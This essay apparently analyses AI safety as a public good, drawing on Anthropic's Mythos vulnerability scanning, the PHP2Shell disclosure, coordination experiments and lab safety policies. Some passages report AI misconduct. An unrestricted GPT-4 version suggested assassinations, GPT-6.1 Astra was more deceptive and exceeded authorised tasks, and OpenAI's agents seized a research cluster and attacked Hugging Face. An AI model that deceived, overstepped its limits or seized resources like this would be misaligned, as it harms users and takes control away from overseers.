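In April 2026 Anthropic had a model, Claude Mythos Preview, that could find flaws in software and write *exploits*, programs that use a flaw to break in. *Project Glasswing* (2026), the company's launch statement of 7 April, explains that Anthropic did not offer the model to the public because such abilities would soon spread, perhaps to people with no commitment to safety, and defenders needed to repair important software first. Anthropic therefore gave access to eleven partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation, and to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software.

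Mythos found a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, that let an attacker crash any machine running it just by connecting. It found another in the video software FFmpeg, in a line of code that automated tests had run five million times. In both cases, one discovery was enough for the program's maintainers to write a fix that was available to every user.

Most of the other flaws took longer to fix. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), an update from 22 May, reports on a scan of more than 1,000 open-source projects. Mythos flagged 6,202 flaws it rated high or critical in severity. Reviewers, mostly from outside security firms, checked 1,752 and found that 91 per cent were real and 62 per cent deserved the rating. Anthropic estimated that it had reported 530 serious flaws to maintainers, who had fixed 75, or 14 per cent. Anthropic had yet to report another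 827. Some maintainers asked the company to slow down.

The 14 per cent figure is too low as a forecast, because many of the reports were recent and some maintainers fix flaws without announcing it. But Anthropic concludes that progress now depends on how fast people can check, report and fix flaws, not on how fast they can find them.

Suppose a project receives reports of 20 serious flaws a month and can repair five. A better model that doubled the reports would leave repairs at five, while another programmer who could repair five a month would raise repairs to ten. The number of flaws repaired is the smaller of the number reported and the number the project can repair, so the two stages combine by the weakest-link rule even though discovery by itself is best shot.

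Companies that repaired their own code patched flaws faster. In three weeks, Anthropic's business customers used Claude Opus 4.7, a weaker, publicly available model, to patch more than 2,100 flaws. The comparison is rough because not all of these flaws were serious. Anthropic's plausible explanation is that a company can change its own code immediately, whereas open-source repairs usually depend on volunteers.

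### How much the model mattered

Epoch AI's June 2026 review, *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?*, distinguishes finding flaws from exploiting them. On an index of about 15 benchmarks, mostly of exploit writing, Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a 90 per cent range of three to 13 months. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead. *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*, by the UK government's AI Security Institute, also reports a significant improvement on simulated multi-step attacks.

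The gain in finding flaws is harder to judge. Serious flaws recorded at 21 notable organisations were 142 per cent above their 2025 level in April and 262 per cent above it in May. But Anthropic had promised up to $100 million of free use, so defenders were also searching much harder, and older models might have found many of the same flaws for the same money. The security startup AISLE claims that some small open models can recognise several of the flaws Anthropic publicised, although recognising a known flaw may be easier than finding it. In curl, a heavily audited program, Mythos found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms.

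If the gain came from the model, only the leading lab could have made this contribution. If it came mostly from spending, searching is closer to a total-effort task, because many defenders with ordinary models could divide the code among themselves. Epoch AI takes a position between these two. Earlier models were already very good at finding flaws, but Mythos raised fewer false alarms and judged severity better, which saves scarce time for the people who check reports.

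The best-shot rule also fits a single flaw better than a whole program, because an attacker needs only one flaw that the defenders missed. Suppose defenders repair 90 of a program's 100 serious flaws, and attackers have an independent 10 per cent chance of finding each of the other ten. The attackers still have a 65 per cent chance of finding at least one. The result for curl is encouraging in this respect, because it suggests that repeated audits can leave very little to find.

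### The PHP flaws

PHP is a programming language that runs about 70 per cent of websites. *PHP had a rough week for security, but the pain isn't over yet* (Whittaker, 2026) reports that researchers noticed several worrying bugs in it in 2024, but nobody could exploit them and they stayed in the code. In August 2026 the security firm Calif took part in an OpenAI programme that gives open-source projects access to restricted cyber models. OpenAI's *Patch the Planet* reports that Calif used GPT-5.6 Sol to find a critical flaw in PHP, and that another security firm, Wiz, independently found the same flaw and a second one. Either flaw could let a stranger run code on a website's server.

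Under a strict best-shot rule, once either Calif or Wiz had found the first flaw, the other's work on it was redundant. The duplication was still useful as a warning, because if two teams could find the same flaw within months, a third might find it too and not report it.

The repair took about two months. EconoTimes' *PHP Moves Security Fixes Forward After Vulnerability IDs Leak* (2026) reports that the PHP Foundation, which funds work on the language, said a shortage of specialists and a habit of deciding by consensus had delayed work on one flaw by months. Everyone who knew about the flaw had to keep it secret during that time.

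Keeping a secret is a weakest-link task. If 30 organisations know about a flaw and each has an independent 98 per cent chance of not leaking it, the chance that none does is only 55 per cent. Telling fewer of them would make a leak less likely but leave fewer defences ready. Zorz (2026) reports in *AI-found bugs are expected to rise* that OpenAI plans to let maintainers decide who learns of a flaw first in future cases. The problem will probably get worse. Moussouris (2026), in *PHP2Shell*, expects many more disclosures involving several parties as AI-assisted researchers audit the same basic software.

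In October the flaws' identification numbers leaked, and PHP brought its release forward to the 21st. Arghire (2026) reports in *PHP2Shell Exploitation Started Days Before Patches* that attackers had made their first attempts on the 17th. Greig (2026) reports in *Hundreds of websites taken offline as concern grows over two PHP vulnerabilities* that owners took hundreds of websites offline, and the BBC and the Wikimedia Foundation temporarily limited access to theirs.

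The corrected software came out at 13:40 UTC (EconoTimes, *PHP's Emergency Fixes Highlight Reliance on Limited Security Staff*, 2026). Cloudflare, which filters traffic for many websites, had begun blocking attacks at 03:02 (Krebs, *Widespread PHP Flaw May Cause Many Site Outages Today*, 2026). Some of its customers therefore had partial protection more than ten hours before they could install the fix. When one company filters traffic for many sites, part of adoption also becomes a best-shot task.

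Other owners had to update their own servers, and some could not. The PHP project no longer updates version 8.1 or earlier. The security practitioner Sanabria points out that PHP also runs inside office equipment and 12-year-old home routers, but considers these low risk if outsiders cannot reach them.

Mass attacks did not follow. In the last week of October, Sanabria had seen evidence of successful attacks only on decoy servers, and the public exploits did not seem to work. Irei (2026), in *PHP2Shell postmortem*, asks whether the alarm was an overreaction. That is hard to settle because owners hurried to update and the flaws also turned out to be very difficult to exploit. Calif had a working exploit but did not release it, and an owner judging the danger on 21 October could not have known how long attackers would take to write their own.

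*PHP Patches Seven Critical RCE Vulnerabilities* (Arghire, 2026) reports that PHP fixed seven more critical flaws in November, one of which remained because the October repair was incomplete. Even owners who had updated correctly in October had to update again.

### Which rule adoption follows

An updated website is mostly safe whatever other websites do, like the landowner with a dyke around his own land. If half the sites update, the damage falls by roughly half, or by more if those sites hold the most valuable data. Installing patches is therefore close to a total-effort task. The main exception is a server that attackers can use to reach other organisations.

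By contrast, adoption of safeguards on open-weight models was a weakest-link task. An analyst must therefore classify adoption separately for each harm, even when every discovery is a best-shot task. A progress report that counts discoveries or published methods but omits who uses them is a sign that this step has gone wrong.

### Barriers to sharing

The best-shot rule assumes that others can get the best result and that it works for them. Anthropic deliberately restricted access to Mythos Preview. Participants who had used up their free credits were to pay $25 per million input tokens and $125 per million output tokens. In June the company invited about 150 more organisations, according to *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026), and in October it moved its partners into a wider programme with three levels of access. A small software project outside these programmes could not use the model,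 but it could use any open-source code repaired with it. Sharing such results freely makes restricting a dangerous tool much less harmful to defenders.

Safety methods for AI models are harder to pass on. A lab may keep a method secret because publishing it would help rivals or reveal how the lab trains its models. Even a published method may not work for every deployer. Filtering dangerous material out of the training data does not help a model that is already trained, and a monitor that reads written reasoning is useless for a model that does not produce any.

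Suppose the best method works on the models of six developers out of ten. A second method works on only five, but three of those are developers the first cannot help, so together they cover nine. Under a strict best-shot rule the second method would add nothing, but here it protects three more developers, so "better shot" is the more accurate label. A funder who supported only the leading method would leave four developers unprotected.

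Evaluation tools have a different weakness. They become less informative as models improve. Epoch AI found that several cyber benchmarks barely distinguished Mythos Preview from GPT-5.5 because both models scored close to the maximum. Only newer, harder tests revealed the gap. One good test can serve every developer, but perhaps for less than a year, so someone has to keep funding new ones.

### Safety work that also adds capability

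Blomquist and colleagues describe a further obstacle, which they call "safety-capability entanglement". Some safety work makes AI systems more capable, and some requires very capable systems. Either way, sharing the advance may also spread an ability with dangerous uses.

Glasswing is a clear case of the second kind. Mythos could find flaws for defenders only because it had the skills an attacker would want, and writing a working exploit is one of the best ways to confirm that a suspected flaw is real. Anthropic could share the repairs widely but not the model.

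For the first kind, Guest, Aird and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2023), in *Safeguarding the safeguards*, discuss *alignment*, which they define as how far an AI system acts as its developer intended. A better-aligned model is less likely to cause accidents, but it is also more useful and may attract more investment in capabilities. A model can also become more useful without becoming safer. Before GPT-4's release, OpenAI trained a version to be as helpful as possible. When a tester posed as someone who wanted to slow AI down, that version suggested assassinating leading figures in the field.

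Guest and colleagues also warn of a "dangerous valley", in which a safety advance makes a system safe enough for its developer to release but not safe enough for everyone else. Suppose releasing a model would earn its developer $100 million and benefit other people by $50 million, while a failure would do $2 billion of damage, of which the developer would bear $500 million. The developer would release the model if the chance of failure were below 20 per cent, but the release would be worthwhile for society only below 7.5 per cent. A method that cut the chance from 30 to 15 per cent would therefore lead to a release that cost society $150 million on average, while one that cut it to 5 per cent would bring an average gain of $50 million.

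This is a reason to be careful about what to share and with whom, and Guest and colleagues suggest giving some findings only to groups that work on reducing risk. But it is a weak reason to keep most safety research secret. In the example, the harm arises because the developer bears only a quarter of the damage. A rule that blocked releases above 7.5 per cent would prevent that harm and leave the method available to everyone.

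### Can defenders stay ahead?

Some people hope that frontier labs, which have the strongest models, can find and repair flaws faster than attackers with weaker models can exploit them. Constantin (2026) reports in *PHP2Shell* that OpenAI presents the PHP case this way, saying that frontier AI found the flaws before attackers did.

The evidence on discovery supports this. On the day of the release, a security company was seeing attackers try tools they had written with AI, but none of the tools had succeeded. That fits Epoch AI's finding that the strongest models had improved most at writing exploits, the step where these attackers were failing.

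But defenders must also fix the software and get owners to install the fix before weaker models catch up, and open-weight models are only about four to seven months behind. Suppose finding a flaw takes one month and writing the fix takes two, as it did for PHP. Each month after that, half of the remaining owners who can update do so, while 20 per cent of all owners never update. The table shows the share of systems with the fix by the time attackers can exploit the flaw.

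| Change | Four-month lead | Seven-month lead |
|---|---|---|
| None | 40% | 75% |
| Finding the flaw takes two weeks | 52% | 76% |
| Writing the fix takes one month | 60% | 78% |
| Half of those who never update begin to | 45% | 84% |

Quicker repair helps most when the lead is short. With a longer lead, nearly everyone who will ever update has already done so, and most of the remaining danger is in neglected systems. Faster discovery is never the best improvement in the table, although it is the one a stronger model most directly provides.

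The table may be too optimistic, because attackers can learn about a flaw from its fix, as in the earlier test with Firefox. It may also be too pessimistic about companies that repair their own code and update it automatically. Defenders with frontier models can probably stay ahead of attackers in a browser or a large cloud service, but that lead makes no difference for an old router whose manufacturer has stopped issuing updates.

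### Who pays

*How the PHP Security Team Handles Your Reports* (Daubois, 2026), published a week before the emergency release, says a small group of volunteers and contractors with limited time handles PHP's security work. It asks for money from businesses that depend on the language. Most of these businesses have little reason to contribute. Suppose another specialist would cost $200,000 a year and save each of a million websites $1 a year in expected losses. The work would be worth $1 million a year, but no single website would pay for it.

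A hosting company that bore the losses of 300,000 of those sites would gain $300,000, so it could hire the specialist on its own and still come out ahead. Blomquist and colleagues use the term "privileged group" for actors with enough at stake to provide a public good whatever others do. The work then gets done while everyone else free-rides. As in the earlier total-effort example, though, the company would do less than is best for everyone.

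A frontier lab can be in a similar position. Anthropic says that the open-source projects it scanned support much of its infrastructure. It also sells a tool that scans companies' code, and a public success with Mythos advertises both the tool and the model. Repairing common software also reduces the damage that misuse of the lab's next model could do, and the blame the lab would face for it. The commercial motive for alignment research is even more direct, since customers will pay for a model that does what they ask.

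These motives favour some kinds of work over others. Anthropic committed up to $100 million in credits for its own model but $4 million in donations to open-source security organisations. Credits probably cost the company less than their face value and help to win customers. They can be used to write fixes as well as to find flaws, but maintainers' time turned out to be the scarce resource, and the donations were better suited to buying it.

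Guest and colleagues argue that public funders should favour work that reduces risk a lot relative to how much it adds to a product's usefulness, because companies are likely to neglect such work. Public money spent on other work may only replace what companies would have spent anyway. By that test, a government with money for software security should fund maintainers and replace unsupported systems before it funds another search for flaws.

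## Checking the predictions against how people and firms behave

The predictions about who pays for safety assume that each actor works out its own payoff and acts on it. Economists have tested this assumption by paying people to play the games. They found that the rule for combining efforts changes what people do, though not always as the theory predicts.

Harrison and Hirshleifer (1987), in *An Experimental Evaluation of Weakest-Link/Best-Shot Models of Public Goods*, compared all three rules. They expected the least free-riding under weakest link and the most under best shot, and their results strongly confirmed this when players chose in turn. When players chose simultaneously, their choices only partly approached the theoretical ideal. This difference makes sense at least for weakest link, because choosing in turn eliminates every equilibrium except the best one.

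### Large groups and pairs

Van Huyck, Battalio and Beil (1990) ran a purer test of the weakest-link rule, which Crawford (1991), in *An “Evolutionary” Interpretation of Van Huyck, Battalio, and Beil’s Experimental Results*, describes in detail. Groups of 14 to 16 undergraduates played repeatedly without talking to one another. In each round, every player chose an effort from 1 to 7 and then learned the lowest effort in the group. Each player's earnings for the round, in dollars, were

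0.60 + 0.20 × (lowest effort) − 0.10 × (own effort)

Each player earned $1.30 if everyone chose 7 and $0.70 if everyone chose 1. A player who chose 7 when somebody else chose 1 earned only $0.10. Any level of effort was an equilibrium if everyone chose it, and all the players would have been best off at 7.

Within ten rounds, 72 per cent of players in the large groups were nevertheless choosing the lowest effort. The experimenters then made effort free, and 84 per cent immediately chose 7, the highest level, rising to 96 per cent by the fifth round. The players therefore evidently understood the game. When effort became costly again, 84 per cent dropped to the lowest level within five rounds, although they had just seen nearly everyone choose the highest.

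Pairs facing the same payoffs did much better if the partners stayed together. In fixed pairs, 90 per cent of players reached the highest effort within seven rounds. When partners changed every round, efforts showed no clear trend, so keeping the same partner seems to matter, as well as being in a small group.

A calculation suggests why group size matters. Suppose a player thinks that each of the others will choose either 7 or 1. Choosing 7 pays better than choosing 1 only if the chance that all the others will choose 7 is above 50 per cent. The player therefore needs to be just over 50 per cent confident in one partner in a pair, but about 95 per cent confident in each of the 14 others in a group of 15.

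Goeree and Holt's criterion predicts that effort will collapse if the number of players times the relative cost of effort exceeds 1. Here the relative cost is 0.5, so the product is 7.5 for a group of 15, and effort in the large groups did collapse. For a pair the product is exactly 1, and the criterion makes no prediction. Varian's assumption that a group will settle at its best equilibrium fails badly for the large groups.

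Group size alone does not cause the collapse. In another set of games, payoffs depended on the group's median effort instead of its lowest, so a single careless player could not drag the others down. Groups of nine almost always settled at the median of their first round, whether that was high or low.

### When nobody knows how much is enough

The players in those games knew exactly what each level of effort would earn, but AI developers do not know how good their safeguards must be to prevent a disaster. Carlsson, Ek and Lange tested the effects of this kind of uncertainty in *One bad apple spoils the barrel?* (2024).

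Students in Vienna played in groups of ten, and each student received 20 tokens. Each token contributed paid €0.05 to everyone in the group. A student's first ten tokens cost €0.10 each to contribute, and the other ten cost €0.50 each. If the group missed a threshold, every member lost €15. Under the weakest-link rule, each member had to reach the threshold, while under the total-effort rule, the group's combined contributions had to reach a threshold ten times as high. Before choosing, students told their group how much they planned to contribute, but these plans were not binding.

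| Threshold per person | Weakest link succeeds | Total effort succeeds |
|---|---|---|
| Exactly 15 | 90% | 60% |
| Somewhere from 14 to 16 | 46% | 74% |
| Somewhere from 10 to 20 | 15% | 50% |

When the threshold was known, results were better under weakest link than under total effort, because everyone knew what to do and no one could leave it to others. Giving 15 tokens cost a student €2.75 after their own share of the return, far less than the €15 at stake.

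Wide uncertainty badly hurt the weakest-link groups, but average contributions barely changed, so an official who tracked only the average would have missed the harm. The share of students giving fewer than 15 tokens rose from 1 to 17 per cent. If students behaved independently, that rise would cut the chance that all ten members of a group gave at least 15 tokens from about 90 per cent to 16 per cent.

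The theory had suggested the opposite result. When a total-effort threshold may lie anywhere in a wide range, one person's tokens hardly affect the chance of reaching it, and the only equilibrium in which all players behave alike is for everyone to give nothing. Under weakest link, it is still an equilibrium for everyone to give the same amount, at any level within the range. However, the finding that uncertainty did little harm under total effort may not be robust. In earlier experiments by Barrett and Dannenberg with a very similar design, the success rate fell from 80 to 7 per cent with uncertainty.

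Talking helped much more when people knew what they needed to promise. When the threshold was known, only 30 per cent of weakest-link groups would have reached it in a first round without announcements, compared with 90 per cent after them. When the threshold was highly uncertain, the chance of success rose only from 2 to 15 per cent.

### What students can show about firms

The Texas students could earn at most about $35 in a two-hour session, and all had the same payoffs. A company may have billions at stake, lawyers to advise it and years of dealings with its rivals. Companies also differ in how much they would lose from a disaster, which should make it harder for them to agree on a level of care. The 72 per cent figure therefore can't be used to predict how many AI firms will neglect safety.

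The experiments are more useful for rejecting the assumption that shared interests are enough to produce coordination. If 15 people with identical interests and a simple payoff table cannot reach the outcome they all prefer, a thousand deployers who have never met are unlikely to do so without help. A few frontier labs that watch one another for years have a better chance, because they are more like the fixed pairs in the experiments.

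### Safety policies that refer to rivals

Several leading developers have said publicly how a careless rival would affect their own precautions. If AI safety is a weakest-link problem, we would expect them to lower their precautions to the rival's level, because care above the lowest level is wasted.

Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, the company does not deploy a model with "High" capability until it has sufficiently minimised the associated risks. In April 2025 it added an exception, explained in *Updating our Preparedness Framework*. If another frontier developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, OpenAI "may adjust" its requirements. It would first confirm that the risks had changed, announce the adjustment, and judge that it did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It would also keep its safeguards "at a level more protective", presumably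 meaning more protective than the other developer's. Fortune (2025) reported criticism of the clause at the time.

This is only partial levelling down, since a company that cared only about preventing a strict weakest-link disaster would drop all the way to its rival's level. Staying slightly above the rival, perhaps to avoid blame, fits the weakest-target game better.

The condition about overall risk also depends on the aggregation rule. In the earlier illustration, four models block 99 per cent of dangerous requests and a fifth blocks 20 per cent. If one of the four careful developers relaxes to 50 per cent, someone who goes straight to the most lenient model is still blocked 20 per cent of the time. But the chance of failing to get an answer drops from 19 to 10 per cent for someone who tries all five models, and from 83 to 73 per cent for someone who picks one at random. OpenAI could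 conclude that such a change added no risk only if it assumed that everyone making dangerous requests goes straight to the most lenient model.

Anthropic went further and dropped a safety pledge in February 2026. According to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, the company's original Responsible Scaling Policy committed it to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate protections in place before reaching the next level of capability. PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development* quotes the new policy's reasoning that if one developer paused while others went ahead, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace". In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Mowshowitz says the main change is that Anthropic may now release a potentially unsafe model if someone else has done so first. The July 2026 version of Anthropic's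 *Responsible Scaling Policy* has an appendix headed "Commitments Related to Competitors".

Anthropic's argument sounds like the weakest-link prediction, but under a strict weakest-link rule, pausing alone would be useless without making anyone less safe. Anthropic argues that pausing alone could make the world less safe, because responsible developers would lose the ability to do safety research. That would be true if their research were a best-shot good that only a company at the frontier could produce. Project Glasswing gives the argument some support, since Anthropic needed a frontier model to find those flaws. The argument is also convenient for a company that wants to keep competing, and it does not justify any particular speed of development.

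Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* reports that the heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind have suggested that no AI company could slow down alone without regulators' involvement. They were talking about the pace of development, which is separate from how carefully a company protects a model it has already built.

These policies are evidence of what companies want to be free to do, not of what they have done, and they change often. In May 2026, OpenAI (2026) still called the Preparedness Framework the foundation of its approach to the most serious risks. According to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026), the company was rewriting the framework by August, partly because its forthcoming Astra model might have reached a critical level of cyber capability.

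### Restraint without a promise from rivals

In September 2026 OpenAI shelved the planned October release of another model, GPT-6.1 Astra. The Reuters article *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* quoted the company's safety chief, Saachi Jain, as saying that the model fell short of company standards in alignment tests. The *Wall Street Journal* had reported that the model was more deceptive and had trouble staying within authorised tasks. OpenAI had no guarantee that its competitors would hold back too.

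The decision may not contradict the prediction that firms level down, because the prediction depends on the type of harm. A model that deceives its users or exceeds its instructions hurts paying customers first, and they can switch to another provider. It may also hurt its developer, as OpenAI had learned in July when its own agents gained control of one of its research clusters. A rival's carelessness does not remove these losses, so OpenAI had reason to be careful whatever its rivals did.

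*The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, 2019) groups such private motives under market forces, liability law and regulation. As in the "dangerous valley" example, a profit-driven company holds a model back only if its own expected loss from a failure exceeds what the release would earn, so larger damages or more lost customers can change its decision.

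Askell and colleagues expect these motives to be weaker in AI than in most industries. Customers cannot easily judge how safe a complex model is, and some of the harm falls on people who never bought it. Both problems are probably worse for misuse than for misbehaving agents. A customer notices when an agent deletes the wrong files, but may never learn that the same model would help a stranger plan an attack. But Askell and colleagues also point out that companies consist of people, many of whom care about more than profit, and that treating companies as purely profit-driven can help make them so.

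The Astra decision is therefore good evidence that a leading developer will sometimes give up revenue for safety, but weak evidence about how developers handle weakest-link risks. A harder test would be a company withholding a profitable model to protect strangers when a rival already sold an equally dangerous one. Anthropic's restriction of Mythos Preview is not such a case either, because the company believed it was ahead of everyone else, and restraint has its full effect when no rival offers an equally dangerous model.

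OpenAI may also have given up little by showing restraint. It released GPT-6.2 Astra in mid-November, so the delay to its next flagship was probably no more than several weeks.

### How racing differs from free-riding

A free-rider wants others to take care because their work protects it too, while a racer wants others to delay so that it can overtake them or extend its lead. The racer gains even if the delay makes nobody safer.

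Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, model two firms that each choose how fast to develop AI, from a complete pause to full speed. A firm's profit rises with its own capability and falls with its rival's:

profit of firm i = e^(αAᵢ − βAⱼ)

Here Aᵢ is the firm's own capability and Aⱼ is its rival's. The number α measures how much a firm gains from its own progress, and the smaller number β measures how much it loses from its rival's. Suppose α is 1, β is 0.6, and full speed adds one unit of capability a year. The table gives the continuously compounded growth rate of a firm's profit.

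| Firm's speed | Rival's speed | Growth of the firm's profit |
|---|---|---|
| Full | Full | 40% a year |
| Half | Half | 20% a year |
| Half | Full | −10% a year |
| Full | Half | 70% a year |

When both firms are racing, each would gain 30 points of growth if the other slowed to half speed. A firm that slows alone loses 50 points, even if safety work costs nothing. In an ordinary weakest-link game, by contrast, a careful firm loses only what it spent on wasted effort.

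Askell and colleagues list five conditions that make it easier for companies to hold back together. Three are that companies trust each other, all gain a lot from cooperating and all lose a lot if cooperation fails. The other two are that a company loses little if it holds back and others don't, and gains little if it races while others hold back. In the table, these last two amounts are both 50 points a year, so companies have a strong incentive to race.

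### When joint slowing can last

Without danger, both firms in the example would prefer racing together to slowing together. Fudenberg and Koh model the danger with a "safety threshold", the level of capability that society can handle, which rises steadily as safety research and institutions improve. While the more advanced firm is above the threshold, a disaster could at any time permanently end both firms' profits. Restraint is therefore a weakest-link problem, because one firm that races ahead exposes both to this risk.

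Let g be the speed at which the threshold rises, as a fraction of full speed, and let λ be the rate at which disasters strike while capability is above it. If λ is constant, the outcome depends on two cutoffs:

- Racing is an equilibrium, and lasting joint slowing is not, if λ is below (1 − g)(α − β).
- Both are equilibria if λ lies between that figure and (1 − g)α.
- Joint slowing is an equilibrium, and permanent racing is not, if λ is above (1 − g)α.

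The lower cutoff is the profit growth each firm gives up if both slow to the safe speed. The upper cutoff is the profit growth a firm gives up if it slows while its rival races. If the safe speed is half of full speed, these are the 20 and 50 points in the example, so the cutoffs for λ are 0.2 and 0.5. These values mean an 18 and a 39 per cent chance of disaster in a year.

The next table assumes that the firms start at the safety threshold and discount future profits at 50 per cent a year. Values are in years of current profit.

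| Chance of disaster per year of racing | Value if both race | Value if both slow | Possible equilibrium |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 5.0 | 3.3 | Racing |
| 26% | 2.5 | 3.3 | Either |
| 45% | 1.4 | 3.3 | Slowing |

The firms in the middle row are in much the same position as the Texas students. Both firms would be better off if they both slowed down, but neither can bring that about alone. One way to sustain joint slowing is for each firm to keep to the safe speed as long as the other does, and to race forever if the other speeds up.

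The chances of disaster in the example are very high because each firm counts only its own lost profits. Fudenberg and Koh note that slowing would be easier to sustain if firms also counted some of the harm to society. Even so, fast-growing companies give up a lot by slowing, so they might not slow even when the public would find the danger intolerable.

Faster safety progress helps because firms then have to give up less growth. If the safe speed rose from half to three-quarters of full speed, both cutoffs would halve. But when danger grows in proportion to the distance above the threshold, racing can remain an equilibrium even if safety advances almost as fast as the firms can.

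Unequal firms can also slow down together. The leader holds back while the follower catches up, and then both keep to the safe speed. But if capability is already too far above the threshold, the leader prefers to keep racing, because waiting for safety to catch up would sacrifice too much growth while it remained exposed to danger.

Secrecy makes joint slowing harder because a firm can build a lead before its rival finds out. Fudenberg and Koh model this as a fixed delay between developing a capability and deploying it, and show that in the middle region joint slowing lasts only if the delay is short enough. By their formula, the limit in the example is about 14 months when the yearly chance of disaster is 26 per cent and about seven months when it is 22 per cent. The agents that attacked Hugging Face included models OpenAI had not released, so rivals cannot judge a lab's progress from its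 products alone.

Some of the firms say they want to slow down. Fudenberg and Koh report that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for "pacing the frontier" in September 2026, and that the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI soon voiced support. Critics replied that government intervention could mainly protect the incumbents' profits. The Vienna experiment suggests that such statements can help even if nobody can enforce them. It also suggests a weakness in the model, which assumes that both firms know where the safety threshold is. Real developers disagree about that, and most of the weakest-link groups failed because they were uncertain about the threshold.

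### A race that danger does not slow

Tan (2026) reaches a much bleaker conclusion in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, which presents a model that first appeared in December 2025. In the model, two players compete to deploy artificial general intelligence, a system able to do all human cognitive tasks. The first to deploy takes nearly the whole prize, and a catastrophe would hurt both equally, whichever caused it.

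As a simplified example, suppose deployment has a 20 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe in which each player loses 1,000, and otherwise the first player to deploy gains 100. That player can expect 80 − 200 = −120, while a player who waits as the other deploys can expect −200. Both would be better off if nobody deployed, but each would rather deploy first than let the other do so. If the loss were 10,000, the expected payoffs would be −1,920 and −2,000, so deploying first would still be better by 80.

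A player who waits suffers the catastrophe too, so its size cancels out of the comparison between deploying and waiting. Tan uses the term "suicide region" for the conditions under which players deploy despite an expected loss, and finds that this region grows as the catastrophe gets worse. But in Fudenberg and Koh's model, greater danger makes it easier for players to keep slowing down together.

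The two models differ mainly in what happens when one player waits. Tan assumes that the rival is already racing and will deploy anyway, so waiting does not improve safety. Fudenberg and Koh let firms watch each other and change speed at any time, so one firm's restraint can lead to the other's. Second place is also nearly worthless in Tan's model, while in Fudenberg and Koh's a firm that falls behind still earns profits and can catch up.

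Fudenberg and Koh's assumptions fit the industry better at present. Several companies sell frontier models, the lead changes hands, and rivals often catch up within months. Askell and colleagues call this kind of contest a perpetual race, in which companies compete to stay ahead rather than to reach a finishing line. Tan's model would fit better if developers came to believe that one more advance would settle the contest for good, since a company might act on that belief even if it were wrong.

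Tan also predicts that "warning shots", disasters short of a global catastrophe, will not slow the race. Since the attack on Hugging Face, OpenAI has tightened its safety requirements and shelved a model, and rival chief executives have called for a slower pace. That is some evidence against the prediction, but a company can delay one release while developing the next model as fast as before. The evidence would be stronger if several leading labs slowed their internal development for months and outsiders could verify it.

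## Working out whether a careful developer can make up for careless deployers

A developer and a deployer work on the same product one after the other, so the deployer starts from whatever the developer has built in. Rival labs, by contrast, choose their levels of care in parallel.

The Singapore toymaker FoloToy sold a teddy bear called Kumma that ran on OpenAI's GPT-4o. In November 2025 PIRG, an American consumer group, reported that the bear told users how to find and light matches and talked in depth about sex. FoloToy suspended sales and began a safety review, according to the OECD's *AI Teddy Bear Toy Pulled After Giving Harmful Instructions to Children* (2025). OPB's *Ahead of the holidays, consumer and child advocacy groups warn* (2025) reports that OpenAI suspended FoloToy for violating its policies.

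OpenAI does not allow children under 13 to use ChatGPT, so FoloToy had put a model for older users into a toy for young children. OpenAI could have stopped GPT-4o from discussing matches or sex with anyone, but adults have good reasons to ask about both. FoloToy knew that its users were children, and OpenAI could have found out by asking.

### How care at the two stages combines

Sometimes either the developer or the deployer can stop the harm. Suppose a model gives a harmful answer to 2 per cent of risky requests, and the deployer's filter misses 10 per cent of those answers. Then 0.2 per cent of risky requests lead to harm. If a careless deployer's filter misses half of the harmful answers, the figure rises to 1 per cent, but the developer can bring it back to 0.2 per cent by cutting the model's rate of harmful answers to 0.4 per cent. The two safeguards are what economists call *substitutes*,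 meaning that more of one can replace some of the other.

In other cases, both companies have to do their part. A hospital's chatbot helps a patient who is having a heart attack only if the model detects the emergency and someone at the hospital responds. If the model detects 98 per cent of emergencies and the hospital responds to 90 per cent of the alerts, 88 per cent of patients get help. If the hospital responds to only half, then even with a perfect model no more than 50 per cent get help. The model's detection rate and the hospital's response rate are *complements*, meaning that each is worth more when the other is higher, so improving the model helps least at the most careless hospitals.

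A deployer can also undo the developer's work. *Where Intention Goes, Responsibility Flows* (2026) considers a company that strips the safeguards from a model it uses through the developer's servers, and argues that the developer should then be less liable and those downstream more liable. Suppose the model without its safeguards gives harmful answers to 80 per cent of risky requests, and the deployer's filter misses half of them. Harm then follows from 40 per cent of risky requests, however good the developer's safeguards were.

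The table gives the chance of failure in each case. In the last column, the developer has cut its own failure rate from 2 to 0.4 per cent.

| How the stages combine | Both careful | Deployer careless | Deployer careless, developer better |
|---|---|---|---|
| Either can stop the harm | 0.2% | 1.0% | 0.2% |
| Both must do their part | 11.8% | 51.0% | 50.2% |
| Careless deployer removes the safeguards | 0.2% | 40% | 40% |

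The first row assumes the two stages fail independently, which is doubtful if the deployer's filter runs on the same model it checks.

Developers' and deployers' efforts are probably often complements in AI because the two groups know different things. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (2026) points out that users understand best how they will use a system, but may not know about limitations that someone earlier in the chain has found. A developer can narrow this gap by warning deployers about the limitations it knows of, but it cannot make them read the warnings.

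Even when both the developer and the deployer add safeguards, these may not suit the users. Common Sense Media (2026) found that every AI toy it tested had safeguards around sensitive topics, but 27 per cent of the toys' outputs were unsuitable for children.

A sign that an analyst has mistaken complements for substitutes is that the developer's test results improve with each new model while incidents at careless deployers hardly fall.

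### Hosted access as a means of control

Because a developer can monitor and cut off the users of a hosted model, but not those of a downloaded one, a deployer that removes a hosted model's safeguards may do harm only for a limited time. If the developer has a chance p of catching such a deployer each month, and a share r of those it cuts off return at once under another name, the average time in operation is

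1 / (p × (1 − r)) months

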